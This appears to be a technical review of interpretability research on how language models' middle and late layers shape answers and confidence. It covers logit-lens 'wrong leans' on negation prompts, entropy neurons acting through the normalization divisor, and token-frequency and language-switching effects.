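A positive difference is less informative, because it doesn't guarantee that both answers are right. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". Adding the negation moved the logits in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, but the models preferred the right answer to the negated prompt only 45 to 58 percent of the time. Deng treats the sign of the last layer's difference as the model's decision, so a model can be counted as right about a pair even if it answers one of the two prompts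 wrongly.

The size of the wrong lean is the largest difference, at any layer between 25 and 90 percent of the network's depth, whose sign is opposite to the output's. "Wrong" therefore means opposite to the model's output, but this rarely matters because the outputs were right on at least 97 percent of pairs. A bigger concern is that the measure takes a maximum over many layers, so readings that only fluctuated around zero would also give a positive lean.

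### Checks on the lens

The lean shrank with a tuned lens trained on the same kind of prompts, but returned with one trained on general text. The first lens had therefore probably learned to apply the later correction itself, rather than removing an error introduced by the logit lens.

Transplants into a neutral prompt avoid this problem because they use the model's own layers to read the state. They confirmed the lean toward the wrong answer in the Qwen2.5 models, but in Llama they gave a figure about 30 times smaller than the logit lens did. Part of this gap may come from a difference in scale, since the lens also gave the higher figure in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.487 against 0.129 on a separate set of prompts), but the ratio there is only about 4. The study therefore uses only transplants to compare model families.

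### Which answers depend on the later layers

If later layers correct the lean, weakening them should bring back wrong answers on the pairs with the largest leans. Deng switched off the last 15 percent of layers and found this effect, even though overall accuracy hardly fell. The table shows how often the answer flipped in the third of items with the largest leans and in the third with the smallest.

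| Model and task | Largest leans | Smallest leans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, negation | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, who did what to whom | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

This is causal evidence that some right answers depend on the last layers, but it comes from only about ten pairs (11 percent of a third of 278). Nearly nine in ten of the pairs with large leans stayed right without those layers. Most of the corrections that Deng calls late rescue seem to happen before the last layers. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, the lens reading last disagreed with the output at 55 to 59 percent of the network's depth on average.

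Compression experiments count against the explanation that pairs with large leans are simply harder and would flip under any damage. When Deng replaced late MLP weights with low-rank approximations (simpler matrices with fewer independent parts) in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, pairs with large leans were three to seven times as likely to flip. Rounding all the weights to fewer bits also caused errors, but these had almost no relation to the lean. The size of the winning answer's lead at the output predicted them better. If the lean only measured difficulty, it should have predicted both kinds of error.

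The lean may not indicate dependence on late layers in particular. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, removing half of the MLP channels in middle layers also caused errors mainly on items with large leans, so those items may depend on an intact sequence of layers in general.

### Instruction tuning changes the lean in some families

The study uses transplants to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models. In a single comparison, a *t* value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

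| Model | Change in lean after instruction tuning | *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

The increase in the larger Qwen2.5 models is clear. The decrease in Llama-3-8B is small, and its *t* value is weak evidence given that there were nine comparisons. Llama's leans also seem to be small only on negation, where its lean was 0.05, compared with 0.29 on prompts about who did what to whom. Deng attributes the differences between families to how developers train their models after pretraining. That is plausible, but the families also differ in their pretraining data.

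Fine-tuning can change a model's lean towards the wrong answer without visibly changing its answers. When Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B only on right answers, accuracy on held-out pairs reached 100 percent, but the lean rose from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty for wrong leans in layers at 30 to 85 percent of the model's depth gave the same accuracy and reduced the lean to 0.043. So a model can do this task without first leaning towards the wrong answer.

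### Choosing an answer and writing it down

Scoring two candidate tokens is much simpler than ordinary use of a model, so Deng wrote 96 pairs of short scenarios with answer options A and B and let the models write their answers freely. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 69 percent accurate and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 54 percent accurate, compared with at least 95 percent on the original pairs.

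When the score instead used the probability each model gave to the full text of each option, accuracy rose to 72 percent for Qwen and 85 percent for Llama. Some of this gain may come from more lenient scoring. The new score compares the two prompts in a pair, so it can count a pair as right even if the model would have chosen the same option both times.

Full-text scoring and letter labels failed on different items. With full-text scoring, switching off the late contributions flipped 48 percent of the Qwen pairs with the largest leans and none of those with the smallest. With letter labels, failures were concentrated on pairs with small leans. In a second set of 96 scenarios, the same intervention flipped up to 100 percent of written answers, but only 3 to 39 percent of choices scored by their full text.

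Deng concludes that connecting an answer to a label or a sentence is a separate step from correcting the answer. The connecting step is the closest thing in the study to an output subsystem. But it expresses an answer the model has already chosen, so a failure there doesn't mean that late layers changed the choice.

### Similar and opposite patterns in other studies

All these results come from a single author, who used mostly short, artificial prompts and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) provide independent evidence in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They tested 18 base models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. One task was to name the capital of a state or country whose largest city is not the capital, such as Illinois, whose capital is Springfield, not Chicago.

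In OLMo-2 13B, the logit lens favoured the largest city in the middle layers and the capital in later layers. The smallest GPT-2 model favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout. Across tasks, mid-sized models changed their leading answer most strongly. Very large models may therefore favour wrong answers in their middle layers less often, although in Qwen2.5 the effect of instruction tuning was still growing at 32 billion parameters.

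Lens readings from early layers tend to favour common words, which may have affected these results because "Chicago" is more common than "Springfield". Paired prompts avoid this problem. The control questions, such as Paris against Marseille, don't rule it out, because their right answers are also the more common words. Hu and colleagues found similar patterns with a tuned lens, which reduces this bias but may not remove it.

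On the negated prompts of Zhou and colleagues, later layers instead changed right answers to wrong ones. Starting at a chosen layer, the researchers blocked the last token from attending to any token except itself and the first. This raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral-7B. These results use the best starting layer for each model, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new prompts.

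Blocking attention in only a few layers at a time showed which layers helped accuracy and which hurt it. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, accuracy fell sharply when attention was blocked around layer 14, rose when it was blocked around layer 17, and hardly changed when it was blocked much later. The heads that process the negation and those that promote the wrong answer are therefore only about three layers apart, too close to separate by dividing the network into a reasoning stage and an output stage.

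### When a choice reaches the answer position

Patching can show how early the state at the answer position determines the answer. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used it on Qwen2.5-1.5B after using reinforcement learning to train the model to play tic-tac-toe. They built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the location of one opposing piece and had different best moves. When the model played on one board, it chose the other board's best move in 10 of 100 cases. When they copied in the other board's state at layer 25 of 28, it did so in 66. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 made no difference.

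Whatever determines the move therefore seems to reach the answer position between layers 21 and 25, in the last quarter of the network. The state at that position at layer 17 had no effect on the move, so if a lens gave a wrong move there, we would have no reason to call it a decision that later layers corrected.

Nagar and Tan patched only the answer position, so their experiment can't rule out that the model chose its move earlier at another token and late attention heads only copied the result across. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between a reward soon and a larger one later. Its preference formed gradually over the few tokens that mark the change from the user's turn to the model's. An experiment that patched only one of those tokens could miss part of the process.

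In a control for the tic-tac-toe experiment, the copied state came from an unrelated board, and the model played that board's best move in only 12 of 100 cases. If the state at layer 25 contained a finished choice, copying it should have transferred the move from any board. The remaining layers may still compare the move with the board in the prompt, for instance to check that the square is free. In that case, the model had not finished choosing even at layer 25.

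A model can reach its answer much earlier on other tasks. In *For What Reason?* (2026), a Llama model had to choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences that contained "so" or "yet". Patching the last token's state at about layer 15 or later flipped the choice, and the study concludes that later layers only pass the decision on. If a model settles some answers near its middle layers and others just before the output, its output stage must begin at different layers for different tasks.

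### If right readings are verdicts, so are wrong ones

The usual evidence that later layers override a right answer is that a middle-layer reading gives that answer and removing later components restores it. Deng provides the same kind of evidence that later layers correct wrong answers. The middle layers lean towards the wrong token, and removing the last layers makes the output wrong for some items.

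Correctness alone can't make a middle-layer state a verdict, because it depends on the question and the facts. If GPT-J had reached a verdict when its middle layers correctly labelled a film review, then Qwen2.5 had also reached one when its middle layers favoured the wrong answer on a negated sentence, and its later layers corrected that verdict. If Qwen2.5's wrong answer was only a partial result, GPT-J's correct label may have been one too. Counting only correct middle-layer readings as verdicts makes later layers always appear harmful, because it excludes the cases where they correct an error.

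Treating right and wrong readings differently could be justified if they also differed in some other way, for example if right readings had higher confidence, lasted through more layers, or affected other behaviour as well. In the image classifiers that Kaya and colleagues studied, the right answers that later layers overrode had about half the confidence of other right answers, which doesn't support the idea that right readings have higher confidence.

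A defender of the output subsystem account can accept all this and still argue that the late stage is separable, since a separable stage can correct some answers and spoil others. The defender has to give up only the claim that the late stage does harm on balance. But the account then loses much of its practical appeal, because reading an earlier layer would no longer be a reliable way to get better answers.

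The reply also has to explain how a separate stage could make these corrections. Suppose it treated both contexts in a pair alike, multiplying each lead by a positive number $s$ and adding a constant $c$. Then

$$m_x(L) = s\,m_x(\ell) + c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{DiD}(L) = s\,\text{DiD}(\ell)$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The difference could grow or shrink but never change sign. Whenever a wrong lean becomes a right output, the sign has changed, so the later layers must have treated the two contexts differently. A fixed push towards common words or a general reduction in confidence can't do this.

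The stage would need at least one input that depends on the prompt, such as a signal that the sentence contains a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) found such a signal in Gemma 3-12B, using questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Adding the negation shifted the middle-layer state in similar directions across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean shift. Subtracting the mean shift returned the model to its original answer, such as "Madrid", in up to 49 percent of cases. A single direction therefore carries much of the information that a later stage would need, as near-decomposability requires.

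In this model, however, negation works mainly by weakening the retrieval of "Madrid" while the answer is still forming, rather than by reversing a finished answer. One attention head at layer 31 of 48 reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36 to 9 percent when the model successfully changed its answer, but only to 17 percent when it wrongly repeated the original answer. As this attention fell, less information about the original answer reached the position where the model makes its prediction. Other heads strengthened the general category, such as cities, and some MLP neurons promoted particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

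## How entropy neurons change confidence without changing the answer

A late stage that treats every prompt alike can change how confident a model is in its leading answer, but it can't correct a wrong one. A few neurons in the last layer change confidence in almost exactly this way. Researchers noticed them because their weights looked wasteful.

### Long vectors with little visible effect

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron should have a long output vector only if that vector improves the model's predictions. A neuron in the last MLP can improve only the prediction at its own position, because no later layer uses its output. Yet some last-layer neurons have very long output vectors that change all the logits by nearly the same amount. Softmax ignores a change that is equal for all tokens, so these neurons seem to have no effect on the model's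 predictions.

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) found such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that was among the 100 most active in its layer more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but the logit lens turned the vectors into fairly even distributions over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov suggested that the neurons might add a constant bias to the residual stream.

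*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gave them their present name. It measures how unevenly a neuron with output vector $w$ pushes the tokens:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. Neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 Medium model had the 15th-longest output vector in the network, yet its effect on the logits varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the divisor in the final normalization grew sharply and the entropy of the output rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They compared this to raising the temperature, a number users can divide all logits by before softmax. A neuron one layer earlier lowered entropy, and its output vector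 pointed in almost the opposite direction.

Forcing an activation to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. The researchers also saw cases where higher activation of neuron 945 lowered entropy, and they thought the mechanism might be more complicated.

### Directions that hardly reach the logits

Stolfo and colleagues worked out where these long vectors go. They applied singular value decomposition, which rewrites the unembedding matrix as a sum of simple parts:

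$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad W_U w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot w)\,a_i$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, one for each of its dimensions. Each $a_i$ is a pattern of logit changes across the vocabulary. If a neuron adds one unit along $v_i$, the logits change by the singular value $\sigma_i$ times $a_i$.

GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions. The singular values drop sharply at around the 755th, and the remaining dozen or so are close to zero. This is surprising, because the vocabulary is so large that the matrix could easily give every direction a visible effect. Training has instead left a small region of the stream that the matrix almost ignores, the effective null space. To measure how much of a neuron's output falls there, Stolfo and colleagues put the last $k$ directions into a matrix $V_0$ and compute

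$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^\top w\|}{\|w\|}$$

They set $k$ to 12 for GPT-2 Small and to 40 for LLaMA2 7B, about 1 percent of its 4,096 dimensions. A random vector in GPT-2 Small would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125. The entropy neurons' vectors lie almost entirely in the null space, so their $\rho$ is close to 1.

"Null" somewhat overstates how little these directions matter. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that they affect predictions more than their small singular values would lead one to expect. A singular value weights every token equally, so it can be small for a direction that strongly affects just a few tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, a direction that raises one token's logit by 1 and lowers its main rival's by 1 has a singular value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.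 A direction that moves every token's logit up or down by 0.1 has a singular value of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. Yet the first direction changes the gap between the two rivals by 2 logits, while the second changes it by at most 0.2.

### From extra length to lower confidence

To see how a null-space vector lowers confidence, split the last hidden state into a visible part $h_v$ and a perpendicular null-space part $h_0$. For RMSNorm in a model with $d$ dimensions, with the learned weights multiplied into $W_U$, the logits are

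$$z \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U h_v}{\sqrt{\|h_v\|^2 + \|h_0\|^2}}$$

The null-space part adds almost nothing to the top of the fraction, but it still adds to the bottom. Suppose the visible part has length 3, the null-space part is zero, and three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. If an entropy neuron adds a null-space vector of length 5.2, the total length rises from 3 to $\sqrt{9 + 27}$, or 6. This doubles the divisor and halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

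The formula also suggests why the neurons need such long vectors. A null-space vector of length 0.5 would raise the total length only from 3 to 3.04 and shrink the logits by about 1 percent.

If the state already has a null-space part, the neuron's effect depends on whether it adds to that part or cancels some of it. For example, if the null-space part is 5.2 and the neuron adds 2.6 in the opposite direction, the state's total length falls from 6 to 4 and the logits become about 1.5 times as large. This is how the opposing neuron in GPT-2 Medium can raise confidence. It might also explain why neuron 945 sometimes lowered entropy, if the state's null-space part in those cases already pointed opposite to the neuron's output.

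In GPT-2, the learned offset in LayerNorm also affects the logits, and the divisor $s$ doesn't shrink it. One token's lead over another is therefore $A/s + B$, where $A$ comes from the hidden state and $B$ from the offset. With $A = 2$ and $B = -0.5$, the lead is 1.5 at $s = 1$ and 0.5 at $s = 2$, but at $s = 5$ it is −0.1, so the order has changed. Rescaling therefore preserves the order only approximately in GPT-2, but exactly in Llama models, because their RMSNorm has no offset.

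### Blocking the path through the normalization

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on each token, in either direction. They did this once with the divisor free to change, which gives the total effect, and once with the divisor frozen at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share that depends on the normalization is

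$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

One experiment in GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the last layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the divisor greatly reduced the entropy neurons' effect but did not significantly change that of the random neurons. Entropy neurons appeared in all seven models tested: GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

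The normalization accounted for about 80 percent of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia and Gemma models. In those models, freezing the divisor left more than half of the effect in place, so it is a simplification to say that entropy neurons change only confidence. Dropout during training may partly explain the differences. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had smaller singular values than one trained without it, especially among the last ten, which would give entropy neurons a more effective null space.

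Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the varying divisor in every normalization layer of GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. The three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium still had long vectors in the null space after this change. In the original model, ablating all three lowered entropy by just over 3 percent and changed the loss by 0.1 percent. In the model with fixed divisors, ablating them had no measurable effect on either.

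Fixing the divisors also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Disabling the entropy neurons can't explain all the effects of fixing the divisors. In GPT-2 Small, ablating these neurons in a normally fine-tuned model reproduced the lower entropy of the fixed-divisor model but left a 2 percent difference in loss between the two models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, and ablating the top three entropy neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

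Entropy neurons are easy to miss because the usual method of estimating each component's effect on the output holds the layer normalization divisor fixed. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that this method's estimates of a head's effect on the correct token's logit were off by an average of 49 percent of the typical effect.

### Repeated text

When a long passage repeats, a model can predict the next token with high confidence by copying what came next the first time. Attention heads called induction heads do this copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and raise that token's logit.

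Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages to make 200-token texts. In the second half of each text, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped neurons one at a time, each at its average activation from the first half. Capping neuron 2378 in the last layer reduced entropy by up to 70 percent, so without the cap, this neuron was lowering the model's confidence. Capping two of the other neurons raised entropy slightly.

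The 70 percent reduction was from an entropy that repetition had already lowered, and few texts repeat 100 tokens word for word. In 1,000 natural passages that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, capping the same neuron reduced entropy by up to 20 percent.

Another neuron, 2870, was active mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is riskiest. For example, if a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith" and "Mr." appears again, the next word may be a different name.

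The researchers also traced what activates neuron 2378. They switched off the strongest induction head, in layer 5 of 12 (counting from zero), by making it attend only to the first token of the text. The neuron's average activation in the second half of the text fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. This average reflects the repetition but not which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to the repetition. Adding the same average to the first half of a text had little effect, which suggests that the neuron also depends on other signals. Most of the direct input to the neuron came from later layers, so the induction head probably acts on it through them.

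### The price of a hedge

Stolfo and colleagues describe neuron 2378 as a hedge. On ordinary web text, it slightly increased the loss where GPT-2 Small was right and prevented large losses where the model was confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly continued "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect.

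A two-token example shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose the model's top token leads by 6 logits, and an entropy neuron cuts the lead to 3.

| | Loss at a lead of 6 | Loss at a lead of 3 | Effect of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred token is right | 0.002 | 0.049 | costs 0.046 |
| Preferred token is wrong | 6.002 | 3.049 | saves 2.954 |

The neuron reduces the loss when the model is wrong by 64 times as much as it increases the loss when the model is right, so it lowers the average loss whenever the model is wrong in more than about 1.5 percent of such cases. If the model were right 99.9 percent of the time, the neuron would raise the average loss. Its usefulness therefore depends on it being active in the right contexts, which a fixed temperature can't achieve because it is the same in every context.

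### Other uses of the same directions

Single neurons may not be the best units for studying this mechanism. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for it with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Most features are active on only a few tokens, but some are active on more than 10 percent, and researchers had suspected that these dense features were artefacts of training.

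In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 0.4 percent of features were substantially aligned with the ten smallest singular directions of the unembedding matrix, yet they made up 40 percent of the dense features. One pair pointed in opposite directions, and its activity closely tracked the entropy of the output. Ablating that pair lowered entropy, but much less with the RMSNorm divisor frozen. These results extend the evidence to a newer model and a different method of finding the mechanism. However, some other features in the same region had almost no effect on entropy.

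Sun and colleagues suggest that those features may carry a signal that Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found in LLaMA2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is useful. In that case it usually attends to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 adds a long vector to the first token's stream, almost entirely within the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values. The vector attracts attention but has little effect on the prediction.

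Removing those directions from the hidden states made the model's predictions much worse. To test whether the damage came from the first token, Cancedda swapped the same components between different texts, which changed every position except the first. The swap did not cause the same sharp rise in loss. When the model kept its attention sink, removing a quarter of all the directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

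Deleting the whole null space from a middle layer isn't a clean test of confidence regulation, because it would also break the attention sink. The null space may carry other information too. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses its directions at later tokens to measure how much a model relies on its context.

### Copying from context

Induction heads activate entropy neurons, so those neurons might also restrain copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy" from the context, answer "France" from memory, or give neither answer. The researchers replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average. These neurons made up fewer than 2 in every 1,000 in the last layer. As a control, the researchers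 did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the type of answer changed. Figures in brackets are the averages for the random sets.

| Model | All prompts | From neither to context | From memory to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
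| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

The second column counts only prompts on which the intact model gave neither answer, and the third counts only those it answered from memory. Ablation made the models copy from the context somewhat more often, so the neurons seem to restrain copying. But at most 1 percent of all answers changed type, and in four of the five models the clearest increase came from prompts on which the model had given neither answer. Only Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B switched from memory to context more often than when random neurons were ablated as a control. The overall change was also harder to distinguish from the control in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

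Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changed answers. Rescaling alone can't explain them either, because it keeps the same token most probable. The ablation also couldn't have affected later tokens through attention, since no attention head reads the output of the last MLP. The likely cause is the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, presumably on prompts where two tokens were nearly tied. In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, the LayerNorm offset could also contribute.

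An extreme version of the experiment confirms the direct effects. Holding the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B about three standard deviations above their average changed the type of answer on 99.5 percent of prompts. That model's normalization has no offset, so rescaling alone should not have changed any answers. Such high activations are abnormal, so the result is weak evidence of what the neurons usually do. Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons have relatively short output vectors, unlike GPT-2's, so a search for long vectors would have missed them.

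Evidence from recent models is otherwise limited. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which studies uncertainty in answers based on retrieved documents, ablated the top 30 entropy neurons during conversational question answering. Entropy fell consistently, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same MLP changed almost nothing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds very similar entropy neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Whether much larger models regulate confidence in the same way is still unknown.

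### What rescaling can and cannot change

If Qwen2.5-3B's hidden state gives 3 a higher logit than 1 before an entropy neuron acts, pure rescaling can change the gap between them but can't reverse their order. Entropy neurons therefore don't explain why a model replaces a correct middle-layer answer with a wrong one. When false examples caused such overrides in GPT-J, they acted mainly through later attention heads rather than MLPs. Entropy neurons can explain why a middle layer and the output agree on the answer but differ in confidence.

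Entropy neurons can still affect the text a model generates if it draws tokens at random. Suppose the top token has a 99 percent probability at each of ten steps, with a single alternative each time. The chance of drawing the top token all ten times is 90 percent. Halving the logits lowers the probability at each step to 91 percent, and the chance of drawing the top token every time to 38 percent. One different token early in an answer can lead to a different conclusion, even though halving the logits doesn't change the ranking at any step.

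Rescaling the logits can also change which of two multi-token answers is more probable. Suppose the first answer has token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.99, and the second has 0.6 and 0.6. The first is more probable overall, by 0.40 to 0.36. If ablating an entropy neuron doubles the logits, and there are only two possible tokens at each step, the second becomes more probable, by 0.48 to 0.31. An experiment that scores the full text of each answer could therefore record a changed answer even if no token changed rank.

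### Entropy neurons on the five tests

The Removal and Content tests support treating this mechanism as a separable output stage. Ablating the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium hardly affected its loss, and dividing all logits by one number is the same operation whatever the prompt is about. The repeated-text study also somewhat supports near-decomposability, though only for one neuron in a small model. Neuron 2378 kept most of its response when it received only an average signal that the text was repeating, without the identity of the next token. In Pythia and Gemma models, larger direct effects make the separation less complete.

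The Direction test does not support the claim that this stage does harm. Pure rescaling causes no overrides or late corrections, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. The neurons do reduce loss. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating any one of the three strongest raised it slightly.

Entropy neurons tell us little about the Use test, because they would rescale a finished answer and a partial result in the same way.

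On the Information test, a divisor that varies with the context can carry information about how far to trust the leading token, but it can't supply a missing fact or identify the right token. On repeated text, that information came at least partly from a head in layer 5, so the last layer was applying a signal computed much earlier. Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction and left question answering to later work, so their results don't show how well these neurons distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

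## How the output vocabulary shapes answers and confidence

A model has to express every answer as a token from a fixed vocabulary. The same answer might be an English word or a Chinese one, the letter of an option, or one of several synonyms, and some of these tokens are far more common than others. Late layers help choose among them, so some late changes in a reading come from the choice of token, even when the answer stays the same.

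### The pull of common tokens

Entropy neurons rescale all the logits together, while other neurons in the last layer raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Stolfo and colleagues discovered this second group while testing what a model predicts when it is unsure. Without context, a model's best prediction is each token's overall frequency in the training text. The researchers used Pythia 410M because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens. The higher the entropy of the model's output, the closer the output was to these frequencies.

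A component can cause this drift by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$, the log-frequency direction has the entries

$$v_t = \ln f_t - \text{mean}(\ln f)$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the logits favours common tokens, and adding a negative multiple favours rare ones. To find neurons that work this way, Stolfo and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time, as they had for entropy neurons, which changed the logits from $z$ to $z'$. They then restored the original amount of $v$:

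$$\tilde z = z' + \frac{(z - z')\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

If a neuron affects the loss mainly by moving the output along $v$, this repair undoes most of the effect of ablating it. The researchers call such neurons token frequency neurons. They also found them in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where movement along $v$ accounted for up to about 60 percent of a neuron's effect. In GPT-2 Small, however, entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies much more than token frequency neurons did.

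One of these neurons, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, lowers the model's confidence and brings its output closer to the token frequencies. Its output vector points against $v$, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average already gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants, which is why suppressing them brings the output closer to the frequencies.

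Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Subtracting $v$ from the logits turns these probabilities into the token frequencies and raises the entropy from 0.59 to 0.90. Lowering the logits of common tokens in the last layers can therefore make a model less confident. Unlike rescaling all the logits, it can also change which token ranks first.

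Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, trace the pull of common tokens to the unembedding matrix. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models of 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, they found a single direction $d$ in the residual stream that the matrix and softmax turn into approximately the token frequencies. On this account, a token frequency neuron is one of many components that can add to $d$ or subtract from it. If the normalized final hidden state is $\lambda d$ plus a perpendicular remainder $y$, the output is approximately

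$$p(t \mid \text{context}) \propto f_t^{\lambda}\; e^{u_t\cdot y}$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much the prediction relies on $d$. In passages from Wikipedia, it started high and fell as the model read more. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and jumped when they switched to a different article partway through, so it depends on how informative the context is and not just on its length. In Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero, which means that this part of the state favoured rare tokens. The remainder $y$ can still favour common ones, because perpendicular directions in the stream can have correlated effects on the logits. A low $\lambda$ therefore doesn't contradict the explanation for neuron 417.

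Liu and colleagues also changed $\lambda$ while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 1,536 grade-school maths problems. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.65 at every token reduced errors by 14 percent, raising accuracy from 87.7 to about 89.5 percent. Increasing $\lambda$ lowered accuracy, as did equally large changes in a random direction. In one problem about sharing cookies at a party, the unmodified model continued "There are 4 friends" with a comma and left the host out of its count. With a lower $\lambda$, it continued with "invited" and included him. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but only two did so significantly. Choosing the best of several settings also tends to produce some apparent gain.

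### English words before Chinese ones

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, such as "fleur". The right continuation is 花, "flower". They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the logit lens could show the probability of both versions at each layer. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, went through three phases:

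| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | about 14 bits, out of a possible 15 | none |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | English |
| 71 to 80 | low | Chinese |

For about 30 layers, the lens gave "flower" a high probability, and then the model output a Chinese word with the same meaning. Someone who scored only the English word as correct would mistake this change of language for an override, and someone who scored only the Chinese word as correct would mistake it for a late correction.

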